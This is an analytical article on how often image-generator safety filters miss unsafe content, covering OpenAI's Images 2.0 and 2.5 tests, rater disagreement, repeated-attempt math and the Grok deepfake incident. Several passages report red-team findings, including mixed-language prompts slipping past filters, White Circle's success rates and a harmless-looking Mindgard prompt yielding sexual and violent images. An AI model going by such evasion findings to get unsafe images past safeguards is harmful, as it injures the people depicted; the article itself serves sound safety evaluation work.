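| Sexually explicit content | 85.5% |

These figures are weaker evidence about the filter than they seem. ShieldGemma 2 flagged half the images that students reported for stereotypes, but none of its three policies covers stereotypes, so it must have flagged them for some other reason or by mistake. The test also included no images that people had judged safe, so a filter that flagged half of all images at random would have produced much the same result. When Panchal and colleagues tested ShieldGemma 2 on sexual images, it blocked about 90% of the safe ones.

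The result for sexual images is also surprising, because ShieldGemma 2 missed only 6.4% of the unsafe images in that earlier test. The students may have used the label more broadly than Google does. In their training workshops, the example of sexual harm was a suggestive picture of a partly unclothed woman, which may not meet Google's definition of sexually explicit content.

Many of the students' objections don't fit the usual safety categories. They reported pictures of people wearing sandals in a temple, a monitor lizard inside a house, Western fast food in place of local dishes and a man waving with his left hand, which some people in Ghana consider rude. A filter could recognise a lizard, but its operator would first have to decide whether such a picture should be blocked. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a generator should respond in these cases. Until a company's policy covers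 such pictures, it is hard to call them misses by the filter.

The researchers also tested whether prompt filters are affected by prompts that mix English with another language. They translated the non-English parts into English and compared the filters' verdicts on the two versions. The text-only version of ShieldGemma passed 39% of the mixed prompts that it flagged in English. For Perspective API, the figure was 25%.

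The filters also made the opposite change, flagging some mixed-language prompts that they passed in English. ShieldGemma flagged 5.5% of the prompts in English and 4.9% in their original form, while Perspective API flagged 20.9% and 20.6%. Mixing languages therefore made the verdicts less consistent but barely changed how many prompts the filters flagged. The comparison uses the English version as a reference, but neither version has a human label, so it doesn't show which verdicts were right.

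All the participants were university students. The researchers gave them instructions in English and encouraged them to draw on local culture and avoid well-known kinds of failure. This was a good way to find harms that other datasets lack, but the resulting mix of images doesn't represent what people in these places usually request.

### What happens when users keep trying

The Nibbler and PLACES results are counts of prompts and images, but a determined user can make many attempts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how often people succeeded within a fixed number of attempts in *Moderator*. Their system changes the generator itself instead of adding an external filter. It has the generator produce examples of the forbidden content, trains a copy of the generator on them, and uses the difference between the two sets of weights to make the original worse at producing that content.

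The researchers recruited 32 people, with an average age of about 22, and asked them to produce particular images with both the original generator and the changed one. The targets were harmless, such as a cat in place of a frightening snake, to avoid exposing participants to harmful material. Participants had 15 attempts at each task and didn't know what rule the researchers had applied. They received $1 for taking part and another $1 if they succeeded against the changed generator.

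All 32 participants quickly produced the images with the original generator. With the changed one, 65% could not produce them within 15 attempts, and the rest needed on average 8.3 times as many attempts as before. Because the sample was so small, the failure rate in a larger group from the same population could plausibly be anywhere from about half to four-fifths.

The experiment shows why a success rate per attempt can understate the risk, although it doesn't provide a miss rate for a filter. Suppose each attempt has an independent 2.8% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is then 1 − 0.972¹⁵, or about 35%, which matches the share of people who succeeded in the experiment. So a safeguard that stops 97% of attempts may still fail against about a third of people who try 15 times. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from their failures. Someone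 with a stronger motive than an extra dollar might also continue much longer.

### When the grader is a model

Human judgements are expensive, so many researchers ask people to grade a small sample and use a classifier for the rest. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, for example, used OpenAI's Moderation API as its main grader because the API had matched two people's consensus on 89.2% of 400 images.

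The two people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.786 before they discussed their disagreements, on the same scale as the Fleiss' kappa used for UnsafeBench. If each person called half the images unsafe, they gave the same verdict on about 89% of images. By that estimate, the classifier agreed with the final labels about as often as the two people agreed with each other before their discussion.

This is a good result, but we can't calculate the classifier's miss rate from it. The classifier's labels differed from the final labels on about 43 of the 400 images. If 100 of the images were unsafe, the miss rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 43 errors were false blocks, to 43%, if they were all misses. The same service missed nearly all the unsafe images in JailbreakDiffBench, so a classifier that does well on one set of images may do poorly on another.

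A grader's own misses can also make the filter's miss rate look lower than it is. If the grader and filter both pass the same violent image, the test counts the image as safe and the filter's decision as correct. This is most likely when the two had similar training data.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) shows how far model graders can disagree. It ran four image classifiers on 7.94 million images used to train a generator. LlavaGuard flagged 1.21% of them and Llama Guard 3 flagged 12.76%, more than ten times as many. The last column of this table gives LlavaGuard's miss rate with each of the other classifiers as the grader, calculated from the published overlap between their verdicts.

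| Grader | Share of images it flagged | LlavaGuard's miss rate by this grader |
|---|---:|---:|
| ShieldGemma | 1.72% | 69% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 2.43% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12.76% | 97% |

The table shows that choosing a different model as the grader can change a filter's miss rate by 28 percentage points, even when the filter and images stay the same. The miss rates don't measure how many unsafe images LlavaGuard actually missed. Most of the training images were probably harmless, so even a grader with a low false-alarm rate would wrongly flag many of them, and those flags count as LlavaGuard's misses. The classifiers also cover different harms.

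### When human raters disagree

Human grading doesn't settle which images are unsafe, because people disagree too. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) studied this disagreement in *Whose View of Safety?*, using 1,000 prompt-image pairs from Adversarial Nibbler. They recruited 637 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, divided into 30 groups by age, gender and ethnicity. At least 20 to 30 people rated how harmful each pair was to themselves and to others, on a five-point scale. The resulting dataset is called DIVE.

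Overall agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.47 for UnsafeBench's three annotators, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because those annotators applied written definitions, while DIVE's raters gave their own opinions. DIVE's researchers also chose pairs on which the original trained raters and submitters had disagreed, so agreement on ordinary images would probably be higher.

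People's backgrounds explain a small part of the disagreement. When a woman and a man rated the same kind of image, the probability that the woman gave the higher harm score was 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57. Young Black raters had the highest agreement of any group defined by age and ethnicity, but it was still only 0.33. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people of similar backgrounds.

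Ratings also depended on whether people were asked about harm to themselves or to others. On a scale from 0 to 4, men gave an average score of 0.85 for harm to themselves and 1.24 for harm to others. Women gave 1.08 and 1.33. Asking men about others raised their average score by 0.39, more than the 0.23 difference between men and women in ratings of harm to themselves. Changing the question in a test can therefore change the labels that the same people give.

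Small differences between groups can still change the verdicts on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety tests by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then comparing the averages with a threshold. Of the 450 pairs in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 (about 5% to 6%) that the others passed. A company with only five raters could therefore get a different set of "truly unsafe" images by recruiting different people.

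The researchers then compared DIVE's raters with three other judges: the trained raters from Adversarial Nibbler, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2. The trained raters flagged 24% of the pairs, LlavaGuard 34% and ShieldGemma 2 25%. But the three often flagged different pairs, and only 9% of pairs were flagged by all three. About two-thirds of the bias pairs (68%) passed all three judges, compared with 38% of the sexually explicit pairs and 35% of the violent ones.

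Measured against the judgments of DIVE's raters, all three had high miss rates for bias. All three did better on sexually explicit images, but only the trained raters and LlavaGuard did better on violence. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that existing safety evaluations miss harms that a more diverse group of raters could catch. That is plausible for stereotypes, which people may recognise more easily if they have experienced them. But the trained raters were applying safety guidelines and DIVE's raters were not, so some of the apparent misses may be images that DIVE's raters found offensive but the guidelines allowed. The comparison also used the higher of each DIVE rater's two harm scores, which makes misses more likely.

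A model told to imitate a particular group was a poor substitute for asking people in that group. When the researchers gave a small Google model, with 4 billion parameters, the age, gender and ethnicity of the person it should represent, the correlation between its scores and those of real people rose from 0.02 to about 0.23. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked the images in the same order as people did. Larger models may do better.

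Scores also don't capture everything that raters mean. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues examined the written reasons that annotators gave for their judgements of AI-generated images. They found that annotators relied partly on personal, social and cultural ideas of harm, and they argue that fixed categories and numerical scores fit poorly with how people reason about safety. A rater may mark an image as harmful because it is badly drawn or disturbing, which may not be a good reason for a safety filter to block it.

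### Counting disputed cases

How disputed images are counted can change a miss rate more than most improvements to a filter. In a hypothetical test, all the raters agree that 60 images are unsafe and split evenly on another 40. The filter catches 57 of the clear cases and 20 of the disputed ones, so its miss rate is 5% if the disputed images are excluded and 23% if they are counted as unsafe.

| Treatment of disputed images | Unsafe images | Misses | Miss rate |
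|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave them out | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Count each as half an unsafe image | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| Count them all as unsafe | 100 | 23 | 23% |

The first and last rows describe the same filter on the same images. If the tester counts the disputed images as safe instead of leaving them out, the miss rate is still 5%, but the filter's 20 flags on those images become false blocks. A company could therefore report a 5% miss rate and call those flags excessive caution, while a critic could report 23% and call the filter too lenient.

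Weighting each image by the share of raters who called it unsafe, as in the middle row, keeps information that a majority vote discards. But it treats all opinions as equally relevant. If half the raters misunderstood the policy, it is better to explain it and ask them again. If they understood it and still disagree, the policy may need more detail about such images.

Adversarial Nibbler's own data show how much a miss rate can depend on whose opinion counts. By the time the DIVE researchers selected their pairs, the competition's dataset had grown to 5,219 pairs. The submitter and all five trained raters called 2,308 of these (44%) unsafe. Only the submitter called another 1,768 (34%) unsafe. A filter that passed those 1,768 pairs missed a third of the dataset if the submitter's opinion counts, but made no mistakes on them if only the trained raters' opinions count.

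## How many unsafe images get past several filters together

A service with two filters shows an unsafe image only if both miss it. If each filter misses 10% of unsafe images, together they miss 1% if their errors are unrelated and 10% if they miss exactly the same images. To find where a real pair falls between these rates, a tester has to run both filters on the same images. OpenAI did this in April 2026 for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and published enough counts to work out the overlap.

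### Two filters in standard mode

In standard mode, OpenAI's 3,112 test prompts produced 685 images that its automated grader labeled unsafe. The image filter caught 598 of them and the prompt filter caught 529. At least one of the two caught 658, so both must have caught 598 + 529 − 658 = 469. The image filter alone caught 129, the prompt filter alone caught 60, and 27 got past both.

| | Image filter catches | Image filter misses | Total |
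|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt filter catches | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| Prompt filter misses | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

The image filter alone would have missed 87 unsafe images (12.7%) and the prompt filter alone 156 (22.8%). Together they missed 27 (3.9%). If the errors of two filters are independent, their miss rates, *m*₁ and *m*₂, simply multiply:

combined miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂

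For these filters, that gives 12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9%, or about 20 images. The actual number was 27, so the two filters seem to share some blind spots. A more general formula allows for this:

combined miss rate = *m*₁ × (miss rate of the second filter on the images that the first one missed)

The image filter missed 87 images, or 12.7%. The prompt filter also missed 27 of those 87, or 31.0%, so both filters missed 3.9% of all the images (12.7% × 31.0%). Among the images that the image filter caught, the prompt filter missed only 21.6%.

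The difference between 20 and 27 could be luck, since independent errors would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. If the overlap is real, it may be because some subjects are harder for both filters. Suppose each filter misses 2% of the images in an easy half of the unsafe set and 30% in a hard half. Even if the filters' errors are independent within each half, about 4.5% of all the unsafe images get past both filters. Multiplying their average miss rates of 16% would predict only 2.6%.

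Zhang and colleagues tested four filters around Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found a much larger overlap in what they missed. If the filters' errors had been independent, about 1.4% of prompts would have produced a risky image that got past all four, but 8.9% did. Some subjects, such as logos, were outside the scope of several filters.

Adding more filters doesn't help with unsafe images that none of them can recognise. If no filter recognises 2% of unsafe images, and each independently misses 10% of the rest, two filters together miss 3.0%, three miss 2.1%, and more filters of this kind would still miss at least 2%.

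All these figures assume that the service blocks an image if either filter flags it. If OpenAI had required both filters to agree, it would have caught only the 469 images in the table's first cell, or 68.5%. Content also has to be flagged twice when a small classifier selects what a larger model will check, as OpenAI does with some of its text. The recalls then multiply instead of the miss rates. Two classifiers with independent errors, each with 90% recall, would catch 81% of unsafe content this way, compared with 99% if either could block it alone.

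When either filter can block a request, their false blocks of harmless requests also add up. Two filters that each stop 5% of harmless requests could together stop up to 10%. The April results don't include false blocks, but OpenAI (2025) had measured this effect for GPT-4o's image generator. Adding refusals by the chat model raised the safety score from 95.5% to 97.1% but cut the share of permitted requests fulfilled from 94.1% to 85.6%.

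### Why the miss rate tripled in thinking mode

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which reasons about the request and can search the web before making an image. It produced so few unsafe images from the 3,112 prompts that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more, for a total of 6,944 images.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Unsafe images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
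| Missed by the image filter | 87 (12.7%) | 107 (23.1%) |
| Missed by the prompt filter | 156 (22.8%) | 242 (52.2%) |
| Missed by both, if errors were independent | 20 (2.9%) | 56 (12.0%) |
| Actually missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Unsafe-shown rate | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The combined miss rate more than tripled in thinking mode, from 3.9% to 12.5%, because each filter did worse individually. Overlap between the filters can't explain the increase, since the 58 combined misses are close to the 56 that independent errors would give. The unsafe-shown rate hardly changed, because thinking mode made less than a third as many unsafe images per prompt.

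OpenAI attributes the smaller number of unsafe images to training, which taught the thinking model to turn a forbidden request into a safe one and draw that instead. OpenAI doesn't explain why the filters missed a larger share of the unsafe images that remained. A likely reason is that the model avoided the violations that were easiest to recognise, which the filters also caught most reliably.

In a hypothetical example, a generator makes 1,000 unsafe images, 800 of them obvious and 200 subtle. The filters miss 1% of the obvious ones and 16% of the subtle ones, for a total of 8 + 32 = 40 misses, or 4%. After retraining, the generator makes only 50 obvious images but still makes 200 subtle ones. The same filters now miss 13% of the 250 images (32 or 33). Their overall miss rate has more than tripled, even though their miss rate for each kind of image hasn't changed.

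Thinking mode may also have made the prompt filter's task harder. If the model adds details from its own planning or a web search, the finished image depends less on the words the user typed. This would fit the prompt filter missing more than half of the unsafe images in thinking mode, but the counts can't separate the two explanations. The counts are also less precise than they look, because OpenAI ran the same prompts repeatedly, so one difficult prompt could account for several of the 58 misses.

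If the filters had kept their 3.9% miss rate, thinking mode would have had an unsafe-shown rate of about 0.26%. The actual rate was 0.84%, so nearly all the benefit of the safer generator disappeared. A company that retrains its generator therefore has to test the filters again, because it can't estimate the new unsafe-shown rate by multiplying the new share of unsafe images by the filters' old miss rate.

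An unsafe-shown rate also counts a mild violation and an extreme one equally. *A Safety Report* compares Google's Nano Banana Pro, which modifies risky prompts to produce milder images, with ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, which relies more on blocking. When a request gets past Seedream's filters, the result tends to be highly toxic or disturbing. On the report's main benchmark, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's, but these percentages don't show how severe the unsafe images were.

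### The results for Images 2.5

In September 2026, OpenAI tested Images 2.0 and the two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, on the same prompts. The unsafe-shown rate was 1.64% for Images 2.0, 1.09% for Sunburst and 1.41% for Flare.

The table below gives the unsafe-shown rate in each category. Its last two columns show how often the filters blocked Sunburst and the miss rate this implies, which is the unsafe-shown rate divided by the sum of the shown and blocked rates. The true miss rate could be higher, because some blocked requests might have produced safe images.

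| Category | Images 2.0, shown | Sunburst, shown | Flare, shown | Sunburst, blocked | Sunburst, implied miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 22.3% | 4.8% |
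| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 9.2% | 3.7% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 25.4% | 6.2% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 10.2% | 22% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 23.9% | 6.4% |

The filters' results differed most between sexual content and wrongdoing. They blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and missed very little. They blocked only about a tenth of the wrongdoing prompts, because Sunburst usually responded to these with a safe image. But they missed at least a fifth of the unsafe images it did produce, so wrongdoing had the highest unsafe-shown rate of any category. This fits FVH-Bench, where filters often missed harmful images that looked like ordinary documents.

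These rates are based on small numbers of unsafe images. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but if there were again 3,112, the overall rates would correspond to 51 unsafe images shown by Images 2.0, 34 by Sunburst and 44 by Flare. The extremism percentages fit a category with only 39 prompts, in which case the apparent drop from 2.56% to zero is a difference of one image. Even with no unsafe images in 39 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

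OpenAI compared the versions with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which two versions had different outcomes. If the versions are equally good, each should do better on about half of these prompts. The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if there is no real difference. None of the differences in unsafe-shown rate had a *p*-value below 0.05, overall or in any category. Sunburst's rate was a third lower than Images 2.0's, but chance could explain this.

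The test did find that both new models produced safe images more often than Images 2.0 (77.0% for Sunburst and 79.4% for Flare, compared with 75.2%) and that the filters blocked them less often. Both changes were significant overall and for hate, and for Flare they were also significant for violence and the "other" category. OpenAI made 60 such comparisons without adjusting for their number. If nothing had changed, up to about three would have had p-values below 0.05 by chance. Twelve did, so at least some of the improvement in the generators is probably real.

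For hate, both new models made more safe images while the unsafe-shown rate stayed at 0.36%. This resembles thinking mode, where the generator avoided many violations that the filters would have caught anyway. But the hate results involve very few unsafe images, so they only weakly support this pattern.

The lack of a significant difference also implies that few prompts led to an unsafe image with both Images 2.0 and Sunburst. If 20 prompts had done so, 31 of the 51 cases would have occurred only with Images 2.0 and 14 of the 34 only with Sunburst, giving a *p*-value of about 0.02. The published value was above 0.05, so the two versions can have had no more than about ten such prompts in common. Most of Sunburst's misses must therefore have come from prompts that had not produced a miss with Images 2.0, and a company that retests only its old misses would overlook most of the new ones.

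### Why results from different tests don't match

Images 2.0 had an unsafe-shown rate of 0.87% in April and 1.64% in September. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but it may have changed the prompts, the grader, the filters or the settings between the two tests. In the September test, which used the same prompts for both versions, the newer version, Sunburst, had a lower rate than Images 2.0, at 1.09%. Comparing Sunburst's rate with the April figure instead would make the new version look worse.

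The same problem affects the results for Images 2.6. According to Arab 48, OpenAI's November test found unsafe-shown rates of 1.72% for the new Sunburst and 2.14% for the new Flare, well above the September rates for Images 2.5. But when OpenAI compared the new models directly with their 2.5 versions, it found no significant overall difference. The November prompts may have been harder or the grader stricter, which would have raised the rates for both versions.

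OpenAI has also changed what it counts as harmful. In the April system card, it describes moving from matching images to a list of categories towards judging the real risk of a harmful outcome. This may make the results more relevant, since an image can match a category without posing much risk. But a lower rate after the change could come from the new definition.

### What a fixed set of prompts leaves out

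A fixed test set is useful for comparing two versions of a system because both get the same prompts. But it covers only the kinds of request that its designers thought of or collected. For GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI had people outside the company try to get around the safeguards, then converted thousands of their conversations into an automated test. Rerunning those conversations shows whether the same requests still work, but not what the same people would try next if those requests failed.

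A test set can also become too easy. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said that recent models were nearly perfect on its standard set of forbidden text requests, so the set was no longer useful for measuring progress. The company introduced a harder set and planned to stop publishing results from the old one. The image tests may be approaching a similar problem, since only around 1% of prompts already result in an unsafe image being shown. A version that halved this rate would show about 16 unsafe images instead of 31 on 3,112 prompts, a difference barely large enough to distinguish from chance.

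People outside the company can try requests that its test set lacks. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) reported in October that the security company White Circle had obtained forbidden sexual images from OpenAI's generators in 13% of attempts. EURweb gives rates of 13.3% for DALL·E 3, 3.3% for GPT-Image-2, 7.8% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, 9.5% for Google's Nano Banana 2 and 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1. Fixing a reported request may also leave similar ones still working, as happened with an innocent-looking prompt described in MyJoyOnline's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

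OpenAI also estimates how often violations occur in ordinary use for text, but not in its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy even without other safeguards, which means about one violation in 2,100 outputs. It based this estimate on the observed mix of conversations with an earlier model.

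### Errors that the grader shares with the filters

If the grader and the filters miss the same unsafe images, the published rates will be too low. Suppose all 685 images that the grader labelled unsafe in OpenAI's April test were unsafe, but they made up only 95% of the unsafe images. The test would then have included about 721 unsafe images, 36 of which the grader missed. If the filters caught those 36 at their usual rate, the true miss rate would still be 3.9%. If the filters missed all 36, they would have missed 63 of 721 unsafe images, or 8.7%, and the unsafe-shown rate would be 2.0% instead of 0.87%. Both true rates could therefore be more than double the published ones, and readers could not detect this from the published counts.

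OpenAI's image filter and its grader could plausibly miss the same unsafe images, because both are reasoning models and may have learned from similar data. An unclear policy could also lead both to make the same mistake.

OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgements for each image, which reduces random errors. If each judgement had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least six of the ten were wrong would be about 0.6%. But if the grader can't interpret a symbol correctly, it is likely to give the same wrong answer all ten times.

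The grader can also make the filters look worse than they are. If it wrongly judges a harmless image unsafe and the filters correctly pass it, the test counts a miss. People could check all 27 recorded misses in an afternoon. Finding unsafe images that the grader overlooked would take more work, because they are among the 2,427 it judged safe. If people examined a random 300 of those and found nothing unsafe, up to about 1% of the 2,427 could still be unsafe, or 24 images, which is nearly as many as the 27 recorded misses.

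### How small rates add up over repeated attempts

OpenAI's unsafe-shown rates are for single attempts, so they understate the risk from people who keep trying, as in the *Moderator* experiment. If *n* independent attempts each have a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.87% and *n* is 50, this gives 1 − 0.9913⁵⁰, or about 35%. The table shows results for three of the rates OpenAI published.

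| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.87% (Images 2.0, April) | 8% | 35% | 58% |
| 1.09% (Sunburst 2.5, September) | 10% | 42% | 67% |
| 1.64% (Images 2.0, September) | 15% | 56% | 81% |

At a rate of 0.87%, a user needs about 80 attempts for an even chance of getting at least one unsafe image. Halving the rate only doubles the number of attempts, which may not stop a determined user.

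But real attempts aren't independent, so the true chance can be lower or higher than the formula gives. One reason is that 0.87% is an average over many different prompts. If every prompt had a 0.87% chance each time it was submitted, someone who picked one at random and submitted it 50 times would have a 35% chance of at least one success. If instead 27 of the 3,112 prompts always worked and the rest never did, that person's chance would still be only 0.87%. In an intermediate case, where a tenth of the prompts each had an 8.7% chance and the rest had none, it would be about 10%.

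The published results don't show which of these is closest to the truth. OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once in thinking mode but published only the combined counts. If it also reported how often each prompt succeeded, other researchers could estimate the risk from repetition directly. The small overlap between the misses of Images 2.0 and Sunburst suggests that few prompts work every time, although the change of generator could also explain it.

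People who learn from their failures may do better than the formula predicts. If a person's chance per attempt doubled from 0.87% to 1.74% after the first 25 attempts, their chance of succeeding within 50 attempts would be about 48% instead of 35%. Failed attempts can also help a company detect misuse. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for repeated attempts at biological misuse, and sometimes suspends the accounts responsible. If it suspended a user after ten attempts at 0.87% each, the user would have had about an 8% chance of getting an unsafe image before the suspension.

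## What a filter outside the generator cannot know or enforce

The filters in OpenAI's tests mostly had to detect something visible in the prompt or the picture, so better training could reduce their misses. Training doesn't help when the harm depends on facts that aren't in the prompt or the picture, when the policy allows the picture, or when nobody has installed a filter.

### Consent, identity and age

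Suppose a woman uploads a photograph of herself and asks an image editor to show her in a swimsuit. A stranger then uploads the same photograph with the same request. A filter that receives only the photograph and the words can't tell the two requests apart. If it blocks a share *b* of such requests, it misses 1 − *b* of those made without consent and wrongly stops *b* of those made with it:

miss rate + false-block rate = (1 − *b*) + *b* = 1

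The operator can choose *b*, but training can't lower the sum, because the requests don't differ in any way a classifier could learn. Moving the safeguard into the generator wouldn't help either, since the generator receives the same photograph and words.

The operator could ask for proof of consent. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated the chatbot Grok and accepted that such a check may be difficult or even impractical on a general-purpose social network or a free chatbot (*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA*, 2026). But the Commissioner didn't excuse the companies, because they had created the difficulty themselves by releasing the tool.

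Sometimes a user's request includes a fact that a filter would otherwise lack. Reuters found that Grok made sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. A filter could have detected the lack of consent from those requests, so this failure was avoidable.

A filter can identify famous people more easily because their faces appear in many training images. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, studied images that Grok made in the last week of 2025. Google's Gemini model identified public figures in 6% of them, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. For a private person, a filter has nothing to compare the face with unless someone supplies a photograph. It may not even be able to tell whether the person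 exists, since a generated face can look as real as a photographed one.

Gemini also classified 2% of the images as showing people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Appearance is an unreliable guide near that age. Suppose a classifier's age estimates follow a bell curve around the true age, with a standard deviation of three years. It would then classify 37% of 17-year-olds as adults. If the operator treated everyone with an estimated age under 25 as a minor, fewer than 1% of 17-year-olds would pass, but the filter would also block images of about 91% of 21-year-olds. Better training could make the estimates more accurate, but some errors would remain because people of the same age look different.

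The same picture can also be lawful in one use and abusive in another. The woman might keep her swimsuit picture, or a former partner might post it to humiliate her. An image filter classifies the picture before either happens.

### Grok's edits of real people

An operator can avoid the question of consent by forbidding a whole class of pictures, but a filter will enforce that rule only if the operator writes it. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (now called SpaceXAI), shows what can happen without such a rule. People can use it in its own app or on Musk's social network, X, where the @Grok account replies to requests in public.

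The @Grok account began editing images around April 2025. In July, xAI gave Grok a new image model that was better at preserving people's faces. On 23–24 December, X added a button for editing pictures on the site, including those posted by other users. Within days, people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children on a large scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports put the total at 1.8 million, and the Privacy Commissioner of Canada took no position on the number.

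xAI told the commissioner that it already ran classifiers on Grok's requests and outputs, including some that looked for words such as "child". It also used lists of digital fingerprints of known child-abuse images. Neither measure suits this kind of misuse, because a request to change the clothes of a person in a photograph needn't mention the person's age, and a newly generated image has no fingerprint on any list.

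xAI and X said that users had deliberately got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. On that account, the classifiers were asked and missed. But this doesn't explain all the images. The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children* describes simple text commands being enough, and xAI itself acknowledged "lapses in safeguards".

xAI's written policy probably explains why many of the images of adults got through. It prohibited sexualising children and depicting a person's likeness "in a pornographic manner". A picture of a woman in a bikini usually isn't pornographic, so a filter could allow it and still enforce the rule correctly. In January, xAI added restrictions on images of real people in revealing clothing, which suggests that its filters had not been checking for such images before.

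Sexualised images of children were already against the rules, so the filters either missed them or didn't check them properly. The commissioner's report doesn't give separate results for the prompt and image filters. It is also unclear how much filtering xAI had. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a legal complaint alleging that xAI lacked industry-standard safeguards, and reports that xAI's safety team supposedly had only two or three people for most of 2025.

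Product choices made the failures worse. An image made in Grok's own app stays private unless the user shares it, but everyone who can read a public thread on X can see @Grok's replies in it, so an unsafe image that the filter misses does more damage there. xAI did not assess @Grok separately for privacy risks, reasoning that the account only gave people another way to reach existing features. It also rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) as a "low" risk because of its existing safeguards.

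### What xAI changed and what regulators found

An external filter works only on the routes where the operator has placed it. X and xAI began their emergency response on 28 December. On 8 January, xAI blocked @Grok from answering requests for sexualised images of identifiable people and limited its image generation to paying subscribers. It applied the same block to Grok's app and to the private chatbot inside X on 14 January. For the six days in between, users could still send a request that @Grok would refuse to the app or the private chatbot without meeting that block.

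AI Forensics found that more than half of the images it sampled from late December showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January, the share was close to 10%. xAI had introduced the block and the subscription limit on the same day, so the figures don't show how much of the drop came from better filtering.

X told the commissioner in March that violations by Grok had fallen by about half, but it didn't give the original number. If the starting point had been 3 million images in eleven days, a reduction by half would still leave 1.5 million. xAI gave no figures on how well its changes worked in the standalone app.

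By June, xAI said it had improved detection of minors and of requests to remove or alter clothing, had restricted image generation for people who don't pay, and was testing a system that considers a request's context. These measures address some of the causes, but IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported the same month that explicit images were still on the platform. A filter that checks images only when Grok generates them won't remove images that passed earlier unless the company also runs it on stored files.

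The Canadian commissioner found on 11 June that both companies had broken privacy law. The commissioner considered the matter unresolved because they had not shown that the new safeguards worked, and recommended suspending Grok's image model until they had shown this. The companies disagreed with the findings and kept the model running, but agreed to an annual outside audit of the safeguards.

Other regulators had not reached a decision by late 2026. Ofcom, the British media regulator, was still gathering evidence in October for its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), which it opened in January. Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone app because of gaps in how the law covers chatbots. Vergnolle wrote on 3 December that the outcome of the European Commission's investigation could shape the future of the EU's platform law. None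 of the three annual risk reports X had published under that law assessed Grok.

An operator can give a filter information that the picture lacks. In one of the later changes, SpaceXAI began using people's apparent location to stop those with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography in the standalone app. An operator could similarly check whether the account asking to edit a photograph is the one that posted it. A match wouldn't prove consent, because people also post pictures of others, but the check would distinguish some requests that have identical pictures and wording.

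### A harmless request with a harmful result

The ChatGPT case of June 2026 had less to do with policy. Mindgard, an AI security company, found that a short, harmless-looking request caused ChatGPT to make unexpected images, many of them highly sexualised. Minor changes to the request also produced violent and graphic images, according to The Indian Express.

OpenAI said part of the problem was that the request referred to a file the user hadn't supplied. ChatGPT made a picture instead of asking for the file. The prompt filter had little to find because the harmful content wasn't in the user's words. Its failure to flag the prompt counts as a miss only under OpenAI's April test, which judged prompts by the pictures they produced.

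The image filter had much more information, because graphic violence is visible in a finished picture. OpenAI's April description of its image service includes a check at this stage. The check may have missed the pictures, the policy may have allowed some of them, or a fault may have kept the check from running. OpenAI didn't specify which in its published reply. The Indian Express doesn't report how many attempts were made, so the case shows that the failure was possible but not how often it happened.

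OpenAI investigated and added safeguards against similar requests. It also said it was working on making ChatGPT ask for the missing file. Asking is useful because nobody has to predict what the generator would draw, but it only fixes requests with missing files. If a request for a zombie produces an image that is too gory, the request was still complete as written, so ChatGPT would have had no reason to ask for anything.

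### Models that run without a filter

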